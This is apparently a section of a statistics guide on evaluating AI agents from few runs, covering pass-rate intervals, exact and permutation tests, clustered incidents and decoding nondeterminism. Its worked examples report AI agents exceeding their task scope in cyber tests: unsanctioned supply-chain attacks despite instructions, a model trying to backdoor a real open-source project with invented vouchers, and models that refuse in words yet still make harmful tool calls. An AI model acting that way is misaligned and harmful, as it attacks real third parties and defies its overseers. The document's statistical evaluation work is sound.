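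The May post's main claim is that the length of cybersecurity tasks models can complete has been doubling every few months. This claim doesn't depend on these attempts, because AISI based it on a larger set of shorter tasks and excluded the simulated networks, since it had only two. AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That check addresses the choice of models, but the evidence on the longest tasks is still weak, because only six tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more.

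By December 2026, AISI had found a difference between models large enough to detect with only a few runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that on Zero Energy, a harder simulated network, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra finished 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11, while GPT-5.6 Sol never finished. Mathur doesn't give the number of attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol, but three failures would be enough for p = 2/455 = 0.004 against GPT-6.2 Astra.

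An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. Leaving that run out is reasonable if the fault had nothing to do with the agent, and counting it as a failure would give 11 of 12, which would not change the conclusion here. With three runs per method, one such decision could change the conclusion. A small p-value also does not correct a flaw in the test itself. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a misconfigured router let the agents reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The difference between the models is real under those conditions, but the conditions were easier than AISI had intended.

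### The same percentages with different counts

In September 2026, AISI tested whether agents would attack simulated targets outside the scope of their task. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports a higher attack rate for GPT-6 Astra than for two earlier OpenAI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed attacks in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, but it doesn't give the number of runs for each model.

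Without the run counts, nobody can test the difference. If GPT-6 Astra attacked in 7 of 24 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 16, Fisher's test gives p = 0.16. If they attacked in 14 of 48 and 3 of 48, it gives p = 0.006. Both cases match the percentages. The two models may not have had equally many runs, but if they did, each had at least 48, the smallest number that fits both percentages, and the difference would be hard to attribute to chance.

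AISI's incident report on actions against real targets gives counts of 9 of 43 runs (21%) for Mythos 5 and 1 of 35 (3%) for GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference with p = 0.034. This gap is smaller than the one between 60% and 30% on The Last Ones, but the evidence for a difference is stronger because there were 78 runs instead of 20.

### Four intervals for a pass rate

An interval for each method's pass rate shows how little a few runs can establish. With three runs, different ways of calculating that interval give very different results.

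The *normal approximation* rests on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. If s of n runs passed and p̂ = s/n, the 95% interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂ × (1 − p̂) / n)

When all runs agree, p̂ is 0 or 1, so the square root is zero and the interval has no width. For example, if a method passes all three runs, the formula gives a pass rate of 100% with no uncertainty.

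The *Wilson interval* fixes this by calculating the standard deviation from each candidate pass rate θ instead of from p̂. It contains every θ within 1.96 × √(θ × (1 − θ) / n) of p̂. If none of the n runs pass, the upper limit is 3.84 / (n + 3.84), which is 56% for three runs.

The *Clopper-Pearson interval* uses exact binomial probabilities, just as Garwood's interval uses exact Poisson probabilities. If all three runs pass, its lower limit is the pass rate θ at which three straight passes would have a probability of 2.5%. Solving θ³ = 0.025 gives θ = 0.29.

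A uniform prior treats every pass rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible before the runs. With this prior, the plausibility of a pass rate θ after s passes in n runs is proportional to θ^s × (1 − θ)^(n − s). The *Bayesian interval* contains the middle 95% of this distribution, leaving 2.5% at each end.

| Passes | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
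| 0 of 3 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 56% | 0% to 71% | 0.6% to 60% |
| 1 of 3 | −20% to 87% | 6% to 79% | 0.8% to 91% | 7% to 81% |
| 3 of 3 | 100% to 100% | 44% to 100% | 29% to 100% | 40% to 99.4% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 31% | 0.2% to 28% |
| 3 of 10 | 2% to 58% | 11% to 60% | 7% to 65% | 11% to 61% |
| 6 of 10 | 30% to 90% | 31% to 83% | 26% to 88% | 31% to 83% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% | 69% to 100% | 72% to 99.8% |

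At ten runs with a mixed result, the four methods roughly agree. At three runs, the normal approximation gives an interval that either has zero width or includes negative pass rates. The other three methods give intervals that cover more than half the range from 0 to 1, which fairly reflects the uncertainty after three runs.

### How often the intervals are right

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods on simulated data, where the true pass rate is known. (CLT stands for central limit theorem.) They drew 100 pass rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 results) and checked how often each method's interval contained the true rate. They repeated the procedure five times with different random numbers.

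The normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate less than 95% of the time, and the shortfall was worst in the small datasets. Even with 100 results, they contained it only 92.5% of the time. For the smaller sizes, exact calculation gives an expected rate of about 77% with ten results and 50% with three. Under this design, half of all datasets with three results are all passes or all failures, and these always produce a zero-width interval that misses the true rate.

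With three results, the averages are 96% for Wilson, 99.5% for Clopper-Pearson and 95% for the Bayesian interval. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and consider Clopper-Pearson intervals wider than necessary.

The simulation favours the Bayesian interval, however, because it draws the true pass rates from the same uniform distribution that the interval assumes as its prior. This guarantees average coverage of exactly 95%. Real agents' pass rates don't come from that distribution. If an agent passes 99.9% of the time, three runs will almost always all succeed, and the Bayesian interval will stop at 99.4% and miss the true rate. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated models that were mostly good or mostly bad while keeping the uniform prior. The Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the normal approximation, but the normal approximation is poor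 at three runs. Clopper-Pearson is the only one of the four that guarantees at least 95% coverage at every pass rate, so it suits a claim about an agent that almost never fails.

The *bootstrap*, a popular alternative, has the same problem. It draws new datasets at random from the observed results and measures how much their averages vary. If all three observed results are passes, every new dataset also consists of three passes, so the interval again has no width. In the simulations of Bowyer and colleagues, bootstrap intervals contained the true value less often than they should have, much like intervals from the normal approximation.

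Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, reaches the same view of the bootstrap. The paper introduces evalstats, a Python package that chooses an interval and a test according to the type and amount of data. Arawjo based the choices on simulations of evaluations with fewer than 100 test items, covering pass-or-fail results, ratings on a fixed scale and continuous scores. The package's intervals are designed to contain the true value in slightly more than 95% of cases, which makes them somewhat wider but reduces the risk of falling below 95%.

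The two papers differ on very small samples. Bowyer and colleagues calculate intervals from as few as three results, while evalstats prints no statistics below 15. Arawjo describes this minimum as only loosely based on the simulations, in which it was hardest to control false alarms at around 15 results without losing the ability to detect real differences. evalstats would therefore print no statistics for three runs per method or for AISI's ten attempts. That makes sense for a package that ranks methods automatically, but for a person reading a result of three passes in three runs, an interval from 29% to 100% is more useful than no statistics, because 100% on its own suggests far more certainty than three runs can support.

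### Comparing two pass rates

The zero-width problem is worse in a comparison. If one method passes all three runs and the other fails all three, the normal approximation gives a difference of 100 percentage points with a zero-width interval, although Fisher's test gives p = 0.10 for the same result. Bowyer and colleagues found that, with small samples, normal-approximation intervals for a difference contained the true value far less often than stated.

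Newcombe proposed a better interval in 1998, which combines two Wilson intervals. It gives the range from −12 to +60 points for the difference between the two Mythos Preview checkpoints. The observed shares were 60% (6 of 10) and 30% (3 of 10), a difference of 30 points. The lower Wilson limit for the first share is 28.7 points below 60%, and the upper limit for the second is 30.3 points above 30%. The combined distance is √(28.7² + 30.3²), or 41.8 points, and subtracting it from 30 gives about −12. The other two Wilson limits give the upper end in the same way.

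Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian comparison and consider Fisher's test overly conservative for small samples. With uniform priors, if one method passes all three runs and the other passes none, the probability that the first has the higher pass rate is 69/70, or 98.6%. This looks much stronger than the p = 0.10 from Fisher's test because that test is equivalent to a Bayesian comparison with priors weighted heavily against the observed difference, a result they cite from Altham (1969). With those priors the probability falls to 19/20, and the remaining 1/20 is Fisher's one-sided p-value. The uniform priors assume that the two pass rates are unrelated, which is rarely true of a base model and a slightly modified version of it.

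### Where the normal approximation is good enough

Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of examples, but deliberately don't name a sample size at which it becomes safe. The true pass rate matters as much as the number of runs. With 100 runs and a true rate of 50%, the 95% interval contains the true rate 94.3% of the time. If the true rate is 98%, this drops to 87%, mainly because all 100 runs pass 13% of the time, and the interval then has zero width. The approximation therefore needs a good number of both passes and failures.

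A single run through a large benchmark usually provides enough data for the normal approximation. If an agent solves 375 of 500 independent tasks, the normal approximation gives a 95% interval of 71.2% to 78.8%, and the Wilson interval is 71.0% to 78.6%, a difference of only 0.2 percentage points at each end. Since the Wilson interval is just as easy to compute and also works for three runs, evaluators can use it throughout without deciding whether their sample is large enough.

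## What if the events in a run are not independent?

The exact test for event counts treats every event as an independent coin toss, but in an agent run, one early choice can produce many events. Suppose the office agent in the invented example wrongly decides early in a run that a shared folder holds only temporary files, and deletes five files it has no permission to delete. The engineers record five incidents from one mistake. In a repeat run where the agent judges the folder correctly, they might record none.

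The independent unit is therefore the run, not the event. If each run starts fresh, what happens in one does not affect the next, however closely the events within a run depend on each other.

Anthropic measured this dependence in its model Mythos 5 after AISI's cybersecurity tests of July 2026. It replayed a run from a particular point in the transcript, and the model began its attack on a real software project in 83% of the replays, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. From a fresh start, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions of any kind in only 21% of runs, according to the counts in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). These results show how much the chance of an event can depend on what came before it, but the 83% applies only to runs that have already reached that point, so it can't serve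 as a rate for fresh runs.

### How clusters inflate the variance

Suppose that events occur in independent clusters, and that the number of clusters per run follows a Poisson distribution with mean ν. The number of events in a cluster, M, varies, and a share p(m) of clusters has exactly m events.

The number of clusters with m events is then also a Poisson count, with mean and variance ν × p(m). Each such cluster adds m events to the total. Multiplying a quantity by m multiplies its mean by m and its variance by m², so clusters of this size contribute m × ν × p(m) to the mean and m² × ν × p(m) to the variance. Adding up all sizes gives

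mean = ν × E[M], variance = ν × E[M²]

where E[M] is the average cluster size and E[M²] the average of the squared sizes. For a Poisson count the variance equals the mean, so clustering inflates the variance by a factor of

E[M²] / E[M]

If half the clusters have 1 event and half have 5, E[M] is (1 + 5)/2 = 3 and E[M²] is (1 + 25)/2 = 13, so the inflation is 13/3 ≈ 4.3. An observed total of 17 events then has a standard deviation of about √(17 × 13/3) ≈ 8.6, or about half the total. The 17 events therefore carry about as much information as 4 independent ones, whose standard deviation of 2 is also half their count.

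If every cluster had the average size, the inflation would be 3. Unequal sizes increase it, because the total depends heavily on how many large clusters occur.

Clustering can easily make two equal methods look different. Six incidents against none gives p = 0.031 in the exact test. But if five of the six incidents came from one cluster, there were only two independent events, and two equal methods would finish six against none, in one direction or the other, half the time.

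### Nineteen actions in ten runs

The 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's July tests came in clusters of this kind. AISI writes that they were not separate incidents and that most came from a single sustained line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent. That agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, invented people to vouch for the code, and sent files to real developers. Each step counts as an action, but none would have happened without the decision to attack the project.

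The evidence for a difference between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol depends heavily on what one counts.

| What is counted | Mythos 5, 43 runs | GPT-5.6 Sol, 35 runs | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 17 | 2 | 0.003 |
| Runs with at least one action | 9 | 1 | 0.034 |
| Runs that exposed attack tools through a tunnelling service | 4 | 1 | 0.50 |

The first p-value comes from the exact test for counts, with 43/78 as Mythos 5's share of the exposure. It is too small because the test treats the steps of one attack as independent. The variance inflation factor is the sum of the squared number of actions in each run, divided by the total number of actions, so it depends on how the 17 actions were spread over the nine runs. If eight runs had two actions each and one had a single action, the factor is 33/17 = 1.9. If one run had nine actions and the others had one each, it is 89/17 = 5.2. The 17 actions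 are equivalent to between three and nine independent events, and AISI's description suggests a number towards the lower end.

The second p-value comes from Fisher's exact test on the number of affected runs. An agent that takes nine actions counts the same as an agent that takes one, so the test loses information about severity, but clustering within runs can't distort its p-value.

The last row is about connecting attack tools on the test machine to the public internet. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did this and that four Mythos 5 runs did so independently. Four independent occurrences are better evidence of a recurring tendency than many steps in one attack, but they don't show that Mythos 5 is more prone to this behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol.

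The runs themselves were not fully independent either. One agent left its account details and instructions in public for other agents on the same challenge, and AISI found that later agents used them. If just one of the nine affected Mythos 5 runs went wrong because of material left by an earlier agent, p rises from 0.034 to 0.06, whether that run is counted as clean or excluded. An agent with internet access can change the outside world for later runs, so a fresh start also requires undoing those changes.

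Computing any of these p-values requires the number of runs per model. If Mythos 5 had 100 of the runs and GPT-5.6 Sol had 12, two models with equal rates would be expected to split 19 actions almost exactly 17 to 2. The other five models shared the remaining 44 of the 122 runs and took no unsanctioned actions, but their combined total is weak evidence about any one of them. A model with nine runs and the same 21% chance per run as Mythos 5 would take no unsanctioned actions in any of the nine about 12% of the time.

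The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) calls 17 against 2 "a count, not a rate", because AISI doesn't establish that the two models faced matching conditions. The run totals do give rates, but the conditions may still have differed. AISI used two simulated networks, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without exceeding its scope. If Mythos 5 received more of those prompts, a small p-value could be due to the prompts rather than the model.

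### When counts vary less than Poisson noise

Counts that vary more between runs than a Poisson distribution predicts are called *overdispersed*. Counts of solved tasks usually vary less than it predicts, which is called *underdispersion*. If an agent attempts a fixed set of tasks and solves task i with probability p_i, independently of the others, the number solved has mean Σp_i and variance Σp_i(1 − p_i), where Σ means the sum over all tasks. A Poisson count with the same mean would have variance Σp_i, which is larger unless every p_i is zero.

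Unequal difficulty widens the gap between the Poisson variance and the actual variance. If an agent attempts ten tasks and solves four with probability 0.95, three with probability 0.5 and three with probability 0.05, it solves 5.45 on average. A Poisson count with that average would have a variance of 5.45, and ten equally difficult tasks with the same average would have a variance of 2.48. The actual variance is 4 × 0.0475 + 3 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0475 = 1.08. It is lower because the agent nearly always solves the easy tasks and nearly always fails the hard ones, so most of the variance comes from the three in the middle.

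With such tasks, the exact test for counts can miss a clear difference. If one method solves 23 tasks over three runs and another solves 16, the test gives p = 0.34. But if both methods had the probabilities above, the difference between their totals would have a standard deviation of √(6 × 1.08) ≈ 2.5, and a gap of seven or more would occur only about 1% of the time.

The exact test is therefore too lenient for incidents that cluster and too strict for solved tasks, and both errors can occur in the same runs.

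### What three runs reveal about the spread

The natural check for overdispersion is the *variance-to-mean ratio*, which should be near 1 for a Poisson count. It is the sample variance of the counts from n runs divided by their mean. The sample variance is the sum of the squared distances from that mean, divided by n − 1.

The base model in the invented example had 3, 1 and 2 incidents. The mean is 2 and the sample variance is (1 + 1 + 0)/2 = 1, so the variance-to-mean ratio is 0.5. Method A's ratio is 0.25 and method B's is 1. These ratios show no sign of clustering, but three runs would rarely reveal it.

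The usual test multiplies the ratio by n − 1 and compares the result with a *chi-square distribution* with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which describes the sum of n − 1 squared standard normal errors. For three runs, the probability of a value of x or more is e^(−x/2). The base model's value is 2 × 0.5 = 1, so p = 0.61. To reach p = 0.05, the ratio must be about 3. Inverting the test gives a rough 95% interval of 0.14 to 20 for the base model's true ratio. Three runs therefore can't distinguish a model whose incidents are far more regular than Poisson noise from one whose incidents arrive in large clusters.

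The chi-square distribution is also only an approximation at such small counts. Six independent incidents can fall across three runs in 3⁶ = 729 ways. A split of 5, 1 and 0 gives p = 0.030 by the chi-square formula but 39/729 = 0.053 by exact counting, so only a split of 6, 0 and 0 would reach the threshold. With one incident in total, as for method B, the ratio is always 1 and gives no information about independence.

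As a result, the chi-square test often misses severe clustering. If incidents came in the clusters of one and five described above, with an average of two incidents per run, the test on three runs would detect the overdispersion less than half the time, so a non-significant result is no reason to assume independence. The engineers learn more by reading the transcripts and checking whether the incidents in a run had a common cause.

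### Two models that allow for extra variation

A *quasi-Poisson* model is one of two standard ways to include overdispersion in a comparison. It leaves the rates unchanged and assumes a constant variance-to-mean ratio, φ, so all standard errors grow by a factor of √φ.

The base model had 6 incidents and method B had 1. The natural logarithm of the ratio is ln 6 = 1.79, with an approximate standard error of √(1/6 + 1/1) = 1.08, which gives p = 0.10. If φ is 4.3, the standard error rises to 2.25 and p to 0.43.

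The model needs a value for φ, and three runs are again too few to estimate it well. Pooling all nine runs in the example gives φ = 0.58, which would make the standard errors smaller and the difference look more significant. The engineers shouldn't use a value below 1 for incidents, because clustering is plausible and unusual regularity is hard to explain. A value from many earlier runs of the base model would be better, if the incidents cluster in a similar way.

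A *negative binomial* model assumes that each run has its own rate. Perhaps the agent adopts a careful plan in some runs and a careless one in others. If these rates follow a gamma distribution with mean μ and variance μ²/k, the variance of the count is

μ + μ²/k

The first term is the Poisson noise within runs, and the second is the variation in rates between runs. A small k means the runs differ greatly. With k = 1, a method with a mean of 2 incidents per run has a variance of 6, three times the Poisson value, while a method with a mean of 0.33 has a variance of 0.44, only 1.3 times the Poisson value. In the quasi-Poisson model, both variances would exceed the Poisson value by the same factor.

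The difference matters when engineers consider longer runs. If small clusters occur independently throughout a run, doubling its length doubles both the mean and the variance, so the extra length helps as much as an extra run. If the agent settles on a careless plan at the start, doubling the length doubles μ but quadruples the μ²/k term in the variance. Only additional runs then reduce the uncertainty, because longer runs mostly repeat the consequences of one choice.

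### Shuffling whole runs

A *permutation test* needs no estimate of φ or k. If method B makes no difference, any three of the six runs could equally well have been method B's. The test keeps each run's count intact, reassigns the labels "base model" and "method B" in every possible way, and checks how often the gap is at least as large as the observed one. Clustering within a run doesn't invalidate the test, because all the events in a run are relabeled together.

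The six runs had 3, 1, 2, 0, 1 and 0 incidents, and there are 20 ways to assign three of them to method B. The observed gap between the methods is 6 − 1 = 5, and four assignments give a gap at least that large. Method B has a total of 1 in two of them, when it gets both runs with no incidents and one of the two runs with one incident. In the other two, the totals are swapped and method B has 6. The p-value is 4/20 = 0.2, somewhat higher than the 0.125 from the exact test for counts.

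Now suppose that the base model's six incidents had all occurred in one run, so that its counts were 6, 0 and 0. The exact test would still give a p-value of 0.125. The permutation test would give 1, because the run with six incidents must be in one group or the other, and all 20 ways of dividing the runs leave a gap of at least 5. This is reasonable, since the only large difference in the data is between one run and all the others.

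With three runs per method, the permutation test can't give a p-value below 0.10, even if every base-model run has a hundred incidents and no method B run has any. Fisher's exact test has the same limit because it is this permutation test applied to runs that score only 0 or 1.

### Many runs of the same questions

Pass-or-fail benchmarks have clusters of another kind. If an agent answers the same questions several times, the answers to one question resemble each other, because an easy question tends to stay easy. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measure this with the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC), which comes from research on the reliability of psychological and medical measurements. It is the share of the total variance that lies between questions:

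ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

Here σ_b² is the variance of the questions' pass rates and σ_w² is the average variance between repeated answers to one question. An ICC of 1 means the agent solves each question either every time or never, and an ICC of 0 means all questions are equally difficult and the results differ only by chance.

Mustahsan and colleagues had models answer each question 64 times. They used the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set, which require reasoning and tools and span three difficulty levels, and 50 questions from FRAMES, which require facts from several documents. The table gives some of their results for models with web search. The last column follows from their figures for σ_b² and the ICC.

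| Questions | Model | Accuracy | ICC | σ_w² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 (53) | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 0.078 |
| GAIA level 1 (53) | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 0.054 |
| GAIA level 3 (26) | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 0.044 |
| GAIA level 3 (26) | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 0.094 |
| FRAMES (50) | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.735 | 0.063 |
| FRAMES (50) | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.496 | 0.089 |

GPT-5 solves about 33 of the 53 level 1 questions per run. If the questions are independent within a run, the variance of that count is 53 × 0.054 = 2.9 and the standard deviation is 1.7 questions. A Poisson count with the same mean has a standard deviation of 5.7, so the number of solved questions would be strongly underdispersed.

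Mustahsan and colleagues interpret a high ICC as consistency and write that an accuracy gain is trustworthy only if the ICC also rises. The table doesn't support that rule. At GAIA level 3, GPT-5 has twice GPT-4o's ICC, yet its answers to the same question vary more than twice as much. GPT-4o almost always fails at that level, which makes it very consistent, and its ICC is low mainly because the questions hardly differ in pass rate. On FRAMES, GPT-5's ICC is lower than GPT-4o's, but with 3,200 answers from each model, GPT-5's lead of 14 percentage points on those 50 questions is far larger than chance would explain.

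They also found that the ICC falls as the number of repeats grows. For GPT-4o at level 3, it falls from 0.428 with two answers per question to 0.304 with 64. They recommend at least 32 repeats for complex tasks. Much of the decline comes from their formula, which estimates σ_b² as the plain variance of the questions' average scores. With T answers per question, that variance also includes σ_w²/T of noise. For GPT-5 at level 1, a true ICC of 0.774 would appear with two answers as (0.774 + 0.113)/(1 + 0.113) = 0.797, the value they report. Subtracting the noise term removes this bias, but an estimate from two or three repeats of a few questions is still imprecise.

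For the uncertainty of an average score, Mustahsan and colleagues give two formulas. One treats all answers as independent. The other separates the two sources of variance for n questions with T answers each:

variance of the average = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT)

At level 3, GPT-5 gave 64 answers to each of 26 questions, or 1,664 answers in total. Treating them as independent gives a 95% interval of 42% to 47%. Mustahsan and colleagues report a wider interval, 28% to 60%, which includes both the variation between questions and the variation between answers to the same question. It is wide because the sample has only 26 questions, and it is the right interval for a claim about questions of this kind. For a claim about these 26 questions alone, the between-question variance σ_b² drops out and the interval narrows to 43% to 46%. The interval that assumes independence is therefore too narrow for the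 first claim and too wide for the second.

### Three runs per configuration

The same problem affects comparisons. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested whether models that refuse a harmful request in words still carry it out through a tool call. For each of six models, they compared three system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a user's request): a neutral one, one with a safety reminder, and one that encouraged tool use. They ran every configuration three times. With the safety reminder, for example, the share of interactions in which GPT-5.2 attempted no forbidden tool call rose from 31% to 73%.

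Each model faced 84 configurations (combinations of scenario, field of work and wording) under each prompt, so three runs give 252 interactions. Cartagena and Teixeira compared the prompts with a standard test for two proportions, which treats all interactions as independent, and they acknowledge that correlation within configurations makes this test too lenient. If m runs of one configuration have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their sum is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times the variance under independence. At a correlation of 0.7, similar to several of the GAIA values, this factor is 2.4 for three runs, so 252 interactions provide about as much information as 105 independent ones.

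Of their 18 planned comparisons, 16 still had p-values below 0.05/18 ≈ 0.0028, a threshold corrected for the number of comparisons. As a check, they then kept only one randomly chosen run per configuration, leaving 84 interactions per group, and repeated this with 100 random selections. Thirteen of the 16 results held, including all six comparisons between the neutral prompt and the safety reminder. The three that did not hold had the smallest effects.

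The check is sound, but it discards two thirds of the data by treating the second and third runs as if they added nothing, so the smallest effects may have failed only for lack of data. On the other hand, the original test may have counted each configuration more than three times. For DeepSeek V3.2, Cartagena and Teixeira report p = 7.5 × 10⁻³³ for a change from 21% to 50%, which requires about 750 interactions per group rather than 252. That matches the total over three monitoring settings, so each configuration seems to have entered the test nine times.

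The original test is too strict for a claim about these 84 combinations alone, because unequal difficulty reduces the variance, as it does for solved tasks, but it can be too lenient for a claim about other scenarios of the same kind. Since both prompts faced the same scenarios, a better test would average each scenario's repeated runs under each prompt, then randomly swap the two prompt labels within scenarios. This uses all the data, removes the difficulty that both prompts share, and treats the scenario as the independent unit.

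## Why do identical runs of the same model differ?

Runs of one method differ even when the task, prompt and settings stay the same. Most of the difference comes from random sampling as the model generates text. Turning off sampling doesn't make the runs identical, and it can change the score.

### How a model chooses a token

A language model writes one token at a time. From all the text so far, it computes a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, which usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The *softmax* function turns these scores into probabilities. If token i has logit z_i and the temperature is T, its probability is

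p_i = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A low temperature widens the gaps between the logits, so the most probable token gains. A high temperature narrows them and flattens the distribution.

Suppose the office agent in the invented example has found a full folder, and only two tokens can come next: "ask", with a logit of 2, and "delete", with a logit of 1. The formula then gives "ask" a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−1/T)).

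| Temperature | "ask" | "delete" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 11.9% |

*Stochastic decoding* chooses a token at random according to these probabilities. A pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random, supplies a number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, the program picks "ask" if the number is below 0.731 and "delete" otherwise. At temperature zero, the formula would divide by zero, so software usually takes the most probable token every time, a method called *greedy decoding* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*).

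The chosen token then becomes part of the context from which the model computes the next probabilities. If one run continues with "ask" and another with "delete", every later probability can differ between them. In a chatbot, this may change only the wording, but in an agent, the surrounding program carries out what the model writes. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that selects either active records or both active and pending ones. The two versions differ by a few tokens but return different records, which the agent then reads and acts on.

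Two runs rarely make the same random choices for long. If the model is choosing between two tokens with probabilities of 73.1% and 26.9%, both runs pick the same one with probability 0.731² + 0.269² ≈ 0.61. The chance that they agree on ten such choices in a row is below 1%. Real runs can agree for longer because many tokens, such as the last part of a long word, are almost certain.

### What a random seed fixes

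A *seed* is the number that starts a pseudo-random generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence of numbers. Hydari and Iqbal show that two copies of a model with the same seed and prompt will write the same text if identical contexts always give exactly the same probabilities. The copies start with the same probabilities and the same random number, so they choose the same first token. Their contexts are then still identical, so they choose the same second token, and so on for the rest of the text.

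The condition about equal probabilities often fails in practice. If the random number is 0.7310 and a rounding error moves the boundary between the two tokens from 0.7311 to 0.7309, the agent writes "delete" instead of "ask" despite the fixed seed. A seed also doesn't control anything outside the generator, such as changes to a web page or updates to the provider's model. Some commercial providers accept a seed but promise only to do their best to reproduce the output.

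Evaluators who want to measure variation should give each run a different seed. On a perfectly reproducible system, three runs with the same seed would be identical, so their agreement would not show that the result is stable.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

Greedy decoding often produces different text across identical runs, even though it uses no random numbers. This happens because computers round after every addition, so the result can depend on the order of the additions.

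The order in which numbers are added can change the result, because each intermediate sum is rounded. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, illustrate this with the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit number format in which the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same sum.

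A model's logits come from very long sums, and the order of the additions depends on what else the server is doing. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains why. Servers process requests from many users together, in a *batch*, on multi-core processors. When a batch is large, each core can handle a whole sum. When it is small, some cores would be idle, so the software may divide each sum among several cores and add up the partial results. The number of other requests therefore affects the order of the additions and, as a result, the last digits of the logits. If two tokens are almost tied, that can change which one ranks first.

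Thinking Machines Lab disputes a different explanation, given by many engineers, that the order varies because the cores finish at unpredictable times. Yuan and colleagues also write that the scheduling of parallel computations determines the order. But when Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, it got exactly the same result each time. According to the post, the operations that produce a model's output usually don't depend on which core finishes first. A server that received the same set of requests would return the same outputs, but a user can't control what other people send.

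The lab tested its explanation by giving Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The lab then replaced the server's routines with versions that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical, which supports the lab's explanation. The new routines were also slower. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 responses took 42 seconds instead of 26.

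### How much rounding changes a score

Yuan and colleagues ran four small models with greedy decoding on 12 setups, which combined two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes. Accuracy varied most for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a *reasoning model*, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In BF16, its accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition math problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the setups. The share of heads in 30 tosses of a fair coin has about the same standard deviation. In FP32, the model's accuracy was the same in all 12 setups.

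On MATH500, the same model's score had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points in BF16, although its answers diverged on more than 90% of the problems. Evidently, most of these divergences didn't change whether the final answer was correct, and those that did partly cancelled out over the benchmark's 500 problems. In FP32, answers diverged on 2.2% of the problems.

Reasoning models are more sensitive partly because their answers are longer, which gives them more chances to reach a near-tie between tokens. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which answers more directly, had a standard deviation of 1.71 points on AIME'24. Yuan and colleagues also found that the two leading tokens in reasoning models often have very close probabilities. In one example, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one setup, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another.

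These figures compare different setups rather than repeated runs on one setup. A laboratory that always uses the same hardware and batch size may therefore see less variation, but scores from two laboratories may differ by the full amount.

In *Beyond Reproducibility* (January 2026), Fu, Martínez and colleagues examined which tokens are affected. They ran test questions 50 times at each batch size, alongside other randomly chosen questions, and compared the token probabilities up to the point where the texts diverged. Most probabilities hardly moved, and only about 1% varied by as much as 5 percentage points. The variation was largest for tokens with a probability between about 0.2 and 0.8, and negligible near 0 and 1. Four models and four types of processor all showed this pattern.

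Because of the softmax formula, rounding errors change a token's probability more when it is near 0.5 than when it is near 0 or 1. With two tokens and a temperature of 1, a small change δ in the gap between the logits changes a probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. If rounding changes the gap by 0.04, a probability of 0.5 moves by about 0.01, but a probability of 0.99 moves by only about 0.0004. Fu and colleagues found that the logits themselves varied by similar amounts at all probabilities, as expected if this explanation is right.

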